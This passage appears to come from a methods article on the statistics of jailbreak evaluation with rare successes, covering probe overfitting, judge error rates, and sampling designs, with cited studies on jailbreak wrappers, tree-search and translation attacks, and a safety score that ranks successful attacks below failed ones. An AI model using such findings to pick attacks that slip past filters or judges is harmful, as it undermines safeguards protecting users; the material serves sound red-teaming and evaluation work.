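Suppose the activations were noise, with 4,096 independent random values for each of the 5,000 attempts, and someone labeled 12 attempts as successes at random. A simple probe averages the activations of those 12 and scores every attempt by its dot product with the average. Each of the 12 resembles the average because it contributed a twelfth of it. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, the 12 have a mean score of 341 and the others a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of about 19 in both groups. The probe's AUROC would be 1.00 on these data and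 0.50 on new data.

Real activations are correlated, so they vary in far fewer independent directions than they have dimensions. But even with 50 directions of pure noise, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 0.92 on its training data. With 120 successes, the AUROC would fall to 0.68. So a high AUROC on the training data is no evidence that a probe works.

### Folds with two or three successes

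The usual remedy is cross-validation. The evaluator splits the data into, say, five folds, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. If 12 successes are spread evenly, each fold contains two or three. At a true AUROC of 0.80, the estimate from a fold with two successes has a standard error of 0.19, so one fold could easily give 0.60 and the next 0.95. If the evaluator instead assigns attempts to folds at random, without balancing the classes, there is a 32% chance that at least one fold has no successes. Repeating the process with new folds makes the average more stable but adds no new successes.

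Folds must also be grouped, with all attempts at a request, or all versions of a template, in the same fold. If ten attempts at one request are spread over all five folds, the probe can learn to recognise the request and will seem to predict success. Grouping also shows how little information some data sets hold. If the 12 successes came from two requests, the probe could be trained on successes from only one request and tested on those from the other.

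Choosing the best of many probes inflates the result, even when each probe is tested fairly. With 12 successes, the AUROC of a useless probe has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.083. If an evaluator tests a useless probe on each of 32 layers and reports the best, the expected AUROC is about 0.67. For the best of 1,024 attention heads, it is about 0.76. Both figures assume independent probes. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

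Nested selection removes this bias. The evaluator chooses the layer and other settings by a second cross-validation inside each training set, and uses the outer test fold only once, to score the final choice. But with a dozen successes, the inner folds have about two each, so the choice is close to random. It is then often better to fix the layer in advance, from earlier data or a different model, and accept that it may not be the best one.

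Choosing a threshold on the same data introduces a similar bias. Suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at the score of the lowest-ranked success, so that it flags all 12 successes. The expected TPR on new successes of the same kind is 12/13, or 92%, and the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the TPR is at least 78%.

Label permutation checks the whole procedure. The evaluator shuffles the labels "success" and "refusal" among the attempts, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and records the final AUROC. Repeating this hundreds of times shows the range of AUROCs the procedure produces by chance. If the attempts are clustered, the shuffling has to preserve the cluster structure.

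Even a valid permutation test can give unstable results when successes are very few. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 model-attack combinations with 60 harmful prompts each. It measures how far the successful attacks differed from harmful prompts in general, using the balance between compliant and refusing words in the model's predictions. One multi-turn attack succeeded three times against Llama and three times against Mistral. The measured differences were almost the same, 1.03 and 0.93, but the p-value was below 0.001 for Llama and 0.056 for Mistral. Three successes per model are too few to conclude that the attack affects one model and not the other.

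### Rare-event bias and the number of predictors

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression, which models the log odds of success as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, is approximately unbiased only in large samples, and the number of successes determines whether a sample is large enough. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng showed that it tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. In the simplest case, the bias in the intercept is approximately:

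bias = (p − 0.5) ÷ [n × p × (1 − p)] ≈ −1 ÷ (2k)

With 12 successes, the bias in the intercept is −0.042, which makes the estimated odds about 4% too low. That is small compared with the 29% relative standard error of the success rate. The bias doesn't affect AUROC, because shifting the intercept doesn't change the order of the scores.

Unstable weights do more harm to the ranking. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) cites King and Zeng for the finding that rare outcomes make the weights more variable, and shows mathematically that more variable weights lower the AUROC on new data.

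In the extreme case, some combination of inputs completely separates the successes from the refusals. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit better. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* simulates a rare disease with 2,500 observations per data set and an event rate of 0.5%, or about 12 events. Separation occurred in 24% of data sets when the predictors were uncorrelated and in 90% when their correlation was 0.5.

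Firth's method adds a penalty that keeps the weights finite and removes most of their bias, but it makes the predicted probabilities too high. When successes are rare, these probabilities add up to roughly the number of successes plus half the number of coefficients. A model with an intercept and four weights, fitted to the running example, would predict about 14.5 successes instead of 12. In the rare-disease simulations, the bias of Firth's estimates also grew as events became rarer.

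A long-standing rule of thumb asks for ten events per predictor, which would allow one predictor for 12 successes. Critics object that no single number can be right, because strong predictors need less data than weak ones. Riley and colleagues proposed a calculation that takes this into account. For m parameters, it gives the sample size as:

n = m ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

R² is the Cox-Snell measure of how much the predictors explain. S, usually set at 0.9, is the factor by which the fitted weights would have to shrink to suit new data. If successes are rare and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread among successes and refusals, the formula requires about 16 successes per parameter for a model with an AUROC of 0.7, six for 0.8 and three for 0.9. The rule of ten falls within that range, so it is a reasonable guess for a moderately good model but wrong for many others.

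*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes its simulations by both standards. One scenario has 200 patients and about six events, or 0.75 events per variable. The study kept this scenario because a pretrained model might help most there, and it recorded failed fits as outcomes.

By either standard, 12 successes support one or two predictors. An activation probe with 4,096 weights has 0.003 successes per weight. Such a probe can work only if a penalty on large weights, or a direction chosen on other data, tightly constrains the weights before fitting.

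### A score that ranked successful attacks last

Researchers with few successes can train a score on plentiful data, such as harmful and benign requests, and hope that it also predicts success. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and sent each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once as written and once inside one of five jailbreak templates, which they call wrappers.

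To calculate their score, they inserted a short learned sequence before the user's request and measured how strongly 20 of the model's attention heads attended to it. A classifier turned the 20 measurements into a score. They trained the classifier on other requests, labelled only as harmful or safe, so its training data contained no information about which jailbreaks work. They generated all the responses without the inserted sequence.

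Wrapping the harmful requests raised the number of successes from 5 to 27 in 100. The score still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped benign ones fairly well, with an intent AUROC of 0.803, down from 0.936 without wrappers. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. The outcome AUROC, which compares these two groups, was 0.220 (95% bootstrap interval 0.109 to 0.343).

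A filter based on this score would mostly block attacks that were going to fail anyway. Luo and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts and blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. The filter still caught successful attacks at about 2.6 times the rate at which it flagged benign prompts. But 4 in 27 has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 4% to 34%, so the share of successful attacks that such a filter would stop is very uncertain.

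Luo and colleagues suggest that wrappers weaken the features the score relies on and separately change whatever makes the model comply. They call this a hypothesis because their experiment cannot identify the cause.

### What 27, 10 and 5 successes can support

With 27 successes, the reversal is too large to be due to chance. The reversed score has an AUROC of 0.78, for which Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.057. The resulting interval for the original score's AUROC is 0.11 to 0.33, close to the bootstrap result. The table shows results for the same score on other sets of 100 harmful requests. The last column gives approximate p-values from a rank test, each being the probability that a random ranking would give an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one.

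| Model and requests | Successes | Outcome AUROC (bootstrap interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrapped | 27 | 0.220 (0.109 to 0.343) | 0.00002 |
| Llama, plain | 5 | 0.128 (0.025 to 0.259) | 0.005 |
| Qwen, wrapped | 10 | 0.163 (0.024 to 0.358) | 0.0005 |
| Mistral, wrapped | 70 | 0.491 (0.363 to 0.623) | 0.9 |

Even five successes make a random ranking unlikely, because nearly all of them were close to the bottom, but they are too few to measure how strong the reversal is. For five successes, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval about 1.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval. AUROCs of 0.128, 0.163 and 0.220 are therefore compatible with a single underlying value. The Mistral result has the most successes and shows no reversal. However, Mistral already complied with 68 of the 100 plain requests, so the wrappers had little effect that a score could predict.

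The wrappers complicate the main result. Each covered 20 harmful requests, and three of the five produced only two successes each. The other two must account for 21 of the 27 successes, and the number of within-wrapper pairs that Luo and colleagues report implies a split of 12 and 9. If those two wrappers also lowered the score, the outcome AUROC would fall below 0.5 even if the score could not rank requests within any wrapper.

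Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing successes and failures only within the same wrapper. The AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.323 (interval 0.178 to 0.472). With only the two productive wrappers, it was 0.313, and the interval (0.144 to 0.503) just included chance, 0.5. The 0.220 therefore partly reflects differences between wrappers, and the evidence for a reversal within wrappers is weaker.

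They were right not to give a separate AUROC for each wrapper, because two successes and 18 failures would give a standard error of about 0.2. The successes had a lower mean score than the failures in all five wrappers, but two of the differences were small, and five results in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 0.06. A test for differences between wrappers would not have helped either, because in their simulations it gave a significant result about 16% of the time, whether the wrappers behaved alike or one of them had the opposite pattern.

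Luo and colleagues then extended the analysis to 23 combinations of score, model, attack and judge, which they call cells. The outcome AUROC was below 0.5 in 21 of them. If the cells were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.00007, but all 23 draw on the same pool of 200 requests. They estimated a design effect of 9.3, which makes the 23 cells equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. Even three independent results in the same direction would give a p-value of 0.25, so they reported no sign test. Their pooled AUROC of 0.313 is better evidence because its interval, 0.212 to 0.422, allows for the clustering.

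A bootstrap interval can also mislead when successes are few. For a tree-search attack on 50 requests, the second judge counted three successes. The outcome AUROC was 0.206 with a bootstrap interval of 0.043 to 0.426, making this one of the 12 cells whose intervals lie entirely below chance. But an ordinary rank test on the three successes and 47 failures gives a p-value of about 0.09. After correcting for multiple tests, Luo and colleagues name only two other attacks as still below chance under that judge.

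The largest independent check used 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a separate collection, of which 133 succeeded. The outcome AUROC was 0.359, more than four standard deviations below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. The Llama results therefore support the conclusion that this kind of score can rank successes below failures, and that a high intent AUROC is no reason to expect a high outcome AUROC. They don't support treating 0.220 as a general figure or claiming that the reversal holds for every wrapper or model.

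### A score trained on outcomes

The model's internal signals contained information about success despite the low outcome AUROC. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same kind of measurements, using the outcomes as labels, its AUROC on the wrapped harmful requests was 0.930. As safeguards, they used grouped folds to keep versions of a request together, nested selection, which gave similar values, and shuffled labels, which gave an average AUROC of 0.497 (standard deviation 0.072). They repeated the cross-validation 25 times but did not treat the spread as a confidence interval, because the repeats reuse the same data.

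Luo and colleagues also compared the classifier with a rule that uses only each wrapper's success rate. The rule's AUROC was 0.156 lower, about 0.77, which means much of the classifier's performance could have come from recognising the wrapper. The stricter second judge counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27. On that judge's labels, the classifier's AUROC was 0.883, and they could no longer tell whether it predicted anything beyond the wrapper's success rate. The original score still ranked the attempts in reverse, with an unchanged AUROC of 0.220.

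There is therefore good evidence that information about the outcome exists before the model responds, but not for the exact AUROC of 0.930. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives that figure a standard error of 0.035, which does not account for randomness in training. On WildJailbreak, a classifier trained in the same way had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best model that used only the words of the prompt. Luo and colleagues also scored each of the model's 1,024 attention heads separately but declined to report the best one, because the highest of so many scores means little with only 27 successes.

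### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Luo and colleagues' classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.875 (0.800 to 0.939) on a wrapper they had left out of its training. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, had much less success with a wider range of attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open-weight models (presumably 35 × 300 plus the 300 unmodified prompts), and trained probes on the models' activations to predict which attempts would succeed.

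When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the attempts were successes, so guessing would be 50% accurate. They paired each prompt with every attack and split the attempts at random, so the same harmful request could occur in both sets. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising requests that often succeed. Grouping the folds by request would have prevented this.

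Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher only on Mistral, which had little safety training. They conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt, but allow that there may be common features their probes could not find.

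Small counts are a less likely explanation here than in Luo and colleagues' study, but they still matter for the best-defended model, Llama-3.2-3B. The typical attack method succeeded against it on 2% of prompts, or about six of 300, and the most successful method succeeded on 14%, or about 42. Restricting the test to the ten most successful methods avoided the smallest groups, but it also left out attacks that rarely work, which are the ones that would remain against a well-defended model.

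The two studies used different measures, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A probe that ranks a new attack's successes correctly can still have poor accuracy if all its scores shift up or down. Luo and colleagues' five wrappers are short templates around the same requests and are much more alike than Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods. Two of the five wrappers produced most of the successes in the held-out test. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their classifier would transfer to a different type of attack.

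For a probe trained on the running example, the number of attack families among the 12 successes may matter as much as the number of successes. If all 12 came from one family, cross-validation could estimate how well the probe finds more successes from that family. It could not test the probe on other families, where Kirch and colleagues' results give good reason to expect poor performance.

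## Judge errors when true successes are rare

So far the running example has treated the judge's labels as correct. Suppose instead that 12 of the 5,000 attempts really succeeded and that the judge sometimes mislabels an attempt. Because there are about 416 refusals for every success, even a judge that seldom mistakes a refusal for a success can produce more false successes than true ones.

### How 12 successes become 61

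A judge's sensitivity is its TPR, the share of true successes that it labels successes, and its specificity is one minus its FPR. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% FPR would produce these expected counts:

| | Labelled success | Labelled refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| True refusals | 49.9 | 4,938.1 | 4,988 |
| All attempts | 60.7 | 4,939.3 | 5,000 |

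The judge labels about 61 attempts successes, and about 50 of those labels are false. The apparent success rate is 1.21%, five times the true 0.24%, even though the judge is right about 99% of all attempts. If θ is the true success rate, the general relationship, which Chouldechova and colleagues also give, is:

expected ASR = sensitivity × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when θ is below FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − sensitivity) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge, that threshold is 9.1%. The judge would report a true rate of 8.75%, the figure for Franco's tree search against Fable 5.1, as 8.79%. An evaluator who checked the judge only on attacks that often work could easily conclude that its errors don't matter.

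False successes also hide real differences between models. If model A had 12 true successes and model B had 5, the same judge would be expected to report about 61 and 54. False successes can also create false differences. If both models had 12 true successes but the judge's FPR was 1% on A's refusals and 0.5% on B's, the expected counts would be about 61 and 36, with a p-value of about 0.015. Such differences in FPR do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

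If a judge labels only 12 of the 5,000 attempts as successes, as in the original version of the example, its false positive rate on those attempts can't be higher than about 0.24%. But at that rate, all 12 would be false positives.

### How false successes hide a good score

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 for successes against refusals, and the evaluator tests it against the judge's 61 labelled successes. Only 17.8% of those are true successes. If the false ones score like any other refusal, each has a 50% chance of outranking a random refusal, so:

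apparent AUROC = 0.178 × 0.80 + 0.822 × 0.50 ≈ 0.55

The 1.2 missed successes make almost no difference, because they sit among 4,939 labelled refusals.

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives this estimate a standard error of 0.038 and an interval of about 0.48 to 0.63. The interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, but not the true value. It is also narrower than the interval from 12 correct labels, so the evidence looks better and an evaluator might abandon a useful probe because of it.

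But the false successes may not score like ordinary refusals. Judges tend to err on responses that look compliant, and a probe may react to the same features. The apparent AUROC could then stay near 0.80 even if the probe mostly detected the judge's mistakes. Reading the labelled successes would show whether the probe was detecting true successes or those mistakes.

### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate, p. Solving the equation above for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and originally used for diagnostic tests:

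θ = (p − FPR) ÷ (sensitivity − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges. With the correct error rates, the running example's 1.214% becomes 0.214% ÷ 89%, or 0.24%. The table shows how this result changes when the evaluator assumes slightly different error rates.

| Assumed FPR | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated success rate | Estimated successes |
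|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.24% | 12 |
| 1.0% | 70% | 0.31% | 15 |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.35% | 18 |
| 1.1% | 90% | 0.13% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.80% | 40 |
| 1.5% | 90% | −0.32% | −16 |

An error of 20 percentage points in the judge's sensitivity changes the estimated success rate less than an error of 0.1 points in its false positive rate. If the evaluator assumes a false positive rate of 1.5%, the estimate is negative.

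The correction can be unreliable for rare successes even when its denominator is large, because its numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. Warnings about the correction usually concern the denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found this with a J of about 0.44. In the running example, J is high, at 0.89, and the problem is the small numerator.

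Published corrections have failed in this way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the estimator to correct the measured rates at which recommendation systems named items outside a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when the apparent rate is below 3.2%, the FPR of its classifier for spotting similar review comments. That FPR is based on three errors in 94 cases, so its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.7% to 9.0%. In a jailbreak evaluation, replacing the −0.32% estimate with zero would make a model with 12 true successes appear to have none.

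Even if both error rates were known exactly, the corrected rate would be imprecise, because chance variation in the number of false successes carries over into the estimate of true successes. The standard error would be 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for a perfect judge. The 95% interval around 0.24% would run from below zero to 0.58%.

### Intervals that include uncertainty about the judge

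In practice the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from both sources. With n attempts, m₀ refusals and m₁ successes in the calibration set, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

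They then add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, shift the centre slightly, and cut off the interval at 0 and 1. Suppose the calibration set has 500 refusals, five of them mislabelled, and 50 successes, five of them missed. For 61 labelled successes in 5,000 attempts, their method gives an interval of 0% to 1.2%, and the upper limit is almost the same as the uncorrected rate. With 5,000 calibration refusals and the same 1% error rate, the interval would still run from 0% to 0.75%.

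Because θ is tiny, sensitivity adds very little to the variance. For the running example, the variance is lowest when the calibration set has about 138 refusals for every success. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best ratio with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind. But the evaluator would need about 26,000 labelled refusals to make the error from the FPR as small as the sampling error with a perfect judge, so reading all 5,000 responses would be less work. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval under 10 percentage points wide, which is useful if the apparent rate is 30% but not if it is 1%.

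Other recent work uses simulation to account for the same uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers, which allows for clustering, and draws new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the target rate and both error rates from Bayesian distributions 200,000 times. Its corrected difference between two conditions has an interval of −0.146 to 0.197, which is too wide to support a claim in either direction.

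PPI++ corrects for judge errors differently. It starts from the success rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's rate differs between that sample and the full test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this sample has to come from the model under evaluation, while a Rogan-Gladen calibration set can in principle serve several models. This difference matters a good deal when successes are rare, because a random sample of 500 attempts from the running example could easily contain no true successes, whereas a Rogan-Gladen calibration set can include many from weaker models.

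Lee and colleagues also show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator, unlike several alternatives, remains unbiased when the calibration set and the test set have different success rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this in an experiment where the estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while that of the paper's own method reached 14. Even a bias of 0.7 points would be nearly three times the success rate in the running example. The estimator is also guaranteed to be unbiased only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

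### What tests of judges have found

Many tests of judges use data in which successful jailbreaks are common, so the precision they report is a poor guide to a judge's precision when successes are rare.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for harmful responses. Three people labelled each response, and the published counts imply that about 270 (45%) were successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets. About half of the 400 responses in the first set were positive. The second set contained no outright refusals, and 73 of its 330 responses (22%) were positive.

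*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of the running example. The researchers applied eight judges to 1,040 responses from two open-weight models under one type of attack. One of them labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%.

The table gives each judge's error rates, calculated from the published figures where necessary. The last column shows the precision those error rates would produce if 12 of 5,000 attempts were successes.

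| Judge and study | Successes in test | Sensitivity | FPR | Precision in test | Precision at 12 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Gao | 45% | 97% | 16% | 84% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gao | 45% | 17% | 0.9% | 94% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench judge, Mu | 22% | 75% | 12% | 65% | 1.5% |
| JADES, Mu | 22% | 92% | 3.9% | 87% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, Wan and colleagues | 4.6% | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | 10% |
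| HarmBench classifier, Wan and colleagues | 4.6% | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | 18% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, Wan and colleagues | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% | 83% | 20% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision in its test, 94%, but in the running example 96% of the responses it labelled successes would be failures. Accuracy is no more reliable. The JailbreakBench judge, a language model that gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on Mu's second set, where labelling every response a failure would have been 77.9% accurate.

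JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both of Mu's sets. The first set comes from the same work that introduced JADES, so JADES's result on the second set is more persuasive.

The last column assumes that error rates carry over from one data set to another, but they may not. The HarmBench classifier, which appears twice in the table, caught 97% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures in Gao's test, but caught 56% and wrongly flagged 0.6% in Wan and colleagues' test. The tests used different responses and different human criteria, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Gao cites, found that judges became less accurate, measured against human judgments, when the attack, the model or the type of request changed.

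Plain refusals are probably easier to label than the ambiguous responses in Mu's second set. If only a tenth of the 4,988 refusals in the running example were as ambiguous as those, and JADES made no mistakes on the rest, its precision would be 36% instead of 5.4%. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the FPR on the actual mix of refusals rather than on a set of difficult cases.

Wan and colleagues' results also show that the choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3 according to the human labels, a difference well within chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes against Llama 3, nearly all in response to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool flagged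 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not counted as successes, most of which were refusals that mentioned weapons.

Gao recommends multiplying an ASR based on the judge's labels by the judge's precision. The product is the share of attempts that the judge correctly labelled successes, so it excludes false successes but does not add back the ones the judge missed. The precision has to come from the same data, as Gao advises. In the running example, the correct precision of 17.8% lowers the ASR from 1.21% to 0.22%. The same judge would have a precision of 98.9% on a balanced set, and using that figure would lower the ASR only to 1.20%.

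### When judges disagree and when they miss a whole category

Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show that the judges disagreed but not which one was right. Their translation attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a rubric-based judge. These attacks ranked first of eight under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric.

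For attacks based on a fictional scenario, the rubric counted 37.3% as successes and the classifier counted none, so the rubric was not always the strictest of the three judges. Since the true share of successes is unknown, nobody can calculate the sensitivity or precision of any of these judges from the study.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found judges that recognised almost no successes. Eight language models each sorted the same four sets of 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. A reference model labelled 152, 128, 101 and 41 responses in these sets compliant, or between 4.6% and 17% of each set. On the second set, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses compliant. It called 96 of the 128 compliant answers evasive and the other 32 refusals. It still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the set, mainly because most responses were clear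 refusals.

Two other judges of similar size also labeled most compliant answers as evasive. Bin Safi suggests that they reacted to the style of the answers. The instructions described evasion partly by signs such as fiction or an educational tone, and some attacks produce harmful answers in those styles. The reference model may also have missed successes, since it judged 15% of the second set compliant, while human annotators judged about 28% compliant.

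Bin Safi proposes comparing how often each judge uses each category, which costs nothing and needs no human labels. But the rule applies only if at least one judge puts 10% or more of responses in the category. On the fourth set, no judge put more than 8.6% of responses in the compliant category, so the rule could not be used. It also would not help with 12 successes in 5,000 responses. If a judge missed all 12, its count of zero would look like a very good safety result.

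### False successes over repeated attempts

Judge errors accumulate when a request counts as broken if any of its K responses is labelled a success. If the judge wrongly flags each refusal independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 1%, a request with no true successes has a 9.6% chance of being counted as broken after ten responses, 39.5% after 50 and 63% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues use the figure for 50 responses to show that a judge tested on single responses also needs testing on the complete procedure. To keep the chance below 1% over 50 responses, f would have to be about 0.02%.

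Suppose again that the running example has ten attempts at each of 500 requests, and that the 12 successes fall on different requests. The true share of requests with a success is 2.4%, but the judge's labels would put it at about 11.5%. An evaluator who compared this figure with a rate from single attempts could not tell how much of the difference came from repeated chances to succeed and how much from repeated chances to be mislabelled.

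Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to fall on the same requests, the share of requests wrongly counted as successes grows more slowly with K. If a judge always misreads refusals to 1% of requests and never misreads the others, the share stays at 1% for any K. Choosing the most promising of K responses for the judge to label pushes the share up, because the selection favours responses that resemble successes.

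Requiring two judges to agree sharply reduces false successes if their errors are independent. Two such judges, each with 90% sensitivity and a 1% FPR, would together produce an average of about 0.5 false successes in the 5,000 attempts, but would miss about 2.3 of the 12 true successes. Judges that react to the same surface features would remove fewer false successes. Stricter labelling can also greatly shrink an already small sample, as when Luo and colleagues' second judge cut their successes from 27 to 14.

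### Missed successes and reading by hand

With only 12 successes, each one the judge misses removes a twelfth of the evidence. A judge with 90% sensitivity would find all 12 only 28% of the time, and real judges can be much less sensitive. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, people labelled 600 responses and agreed with an automated panel of three judges on 89.0% of them. The panel still missed 23.6% of true successes, and its miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. At the overall rate, a panel like this would miss about three of the 12.

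The missed successes may also all be of one kind. If three of the 12 came from attacks that use historical framing and the judge labeled all such answers as evasive, the evaluator would conclude that this family of attacks never works. A probe trained on the remaining nine would learn nothing about it. Twelve successes are also too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well. Even if the judge found 11 of them, the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 62% to 99.8%.

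False successes are much easier to deal with. Someone can read all 61 labelled successes in the running example in a few hours and remove the 50 or so that are wrong. The confirmed success rate would then be about 0.22%, and the measured AUROC of a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would return to about 0.80, provided the successes the judge missed were similar to those it caught.

Human annotators make mistakes too. When Gao placed a refusal sentence before harmful text, three language-model judges changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. In a later check of 80 altered responses, the same kind of sentence misled one of two trained annotators twice. Wan and colleagues' annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

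A reader also needs to know whether a wrong answer counts as a success. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used web searches to check whether the instructions in a response would work. On three of four benchmarks, their method rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses previously labeled as successes. At those rates, 12 successes would become between six and nine. But the method also accepted 42% of a set of answers that had been deliberately made inaccurate using models.

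Checking the labelled successes, however carefully, cannot recover true successes that the judge labelled refusals. In the running example, about 1.2 true successes remain among 4,939 labelled refusals. A random sample of 500 of those refusals would contain no true successes 89% of the time. Finding none would leave a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the share of labelled refusals that are true successes. That bound allows for about 30 missed successes, more than twice the total number of true successes.

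True successes are easier to find among responses on which judges disagree. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses. Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three of the 48 successes, so those 918 contain at most three. Someone reading the other 122 would have found at least 45. An evaluator with one judge can't compare verdicts, and has to decide which labelled refusals to sample for a human audit.

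## Sampling designs that make a fixed budget more informative

Reading responses by hand and recording the activations that a probe needs are both slow, so an evaluator with 5,000 attempts may have time to study only a few hundred closely. Leaving out most of the refusals reduces precision only slightly. An evaluator who has not yet made the attempts can gain more by planning them to produce more successes or reveal more about each request.

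### Keeping every success and a few refusals

Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing all the patients they can find (cases) with a small sample of healthy people (controls). King and Zeng recommended this case-control sampling to political scientists who study wars. In their data, 1,042 of 303,814 pairs of countries (0.34%) were at war. Researchers who kept every war and a small sample of the peaceful pairs could save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting new data.

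The running example has a similar base rate. With the 12 successes and 60 random refusals, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.080, compared with 0.077 for all 4,988 refusals. The evaluator has to study only 72 attempts instead of 5,000. When collecting non-events takes time or money, King and Zeng advise against collecting more than about two to five times as many of them as events. They also suggest starting with equal numbers and adding non-events until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. In the running example, the standard error is 0.093 with 12 refusals and 0.085 with 24, and adding more than 60 would reduce it only slightly.

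Sixty refusals are too few to set a threshold with a 1% FPR, because 1% of the sample is only 0.6 refusals. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample, 1.6% of new refusals would score above it on average, but the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the FPR is below 4.9%. An FPR of 4.9% would produce about 243 false alarms among the 4,988 refusals. If the score takes little work to calculate, it is better to score every refusal when setting the threshold and to use the sample only for measurements that take much more work.

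### Restoring the true base rate

Successes make up 16.7% of the 72 sampled attempts, so a logistic regression fitted to the sample predicts far too many of them. If t is the success rate in the full data and y is the rate in the sample, King and Zeng's correction is:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − t) ÷ t) × (y ÷ (1 − y))]

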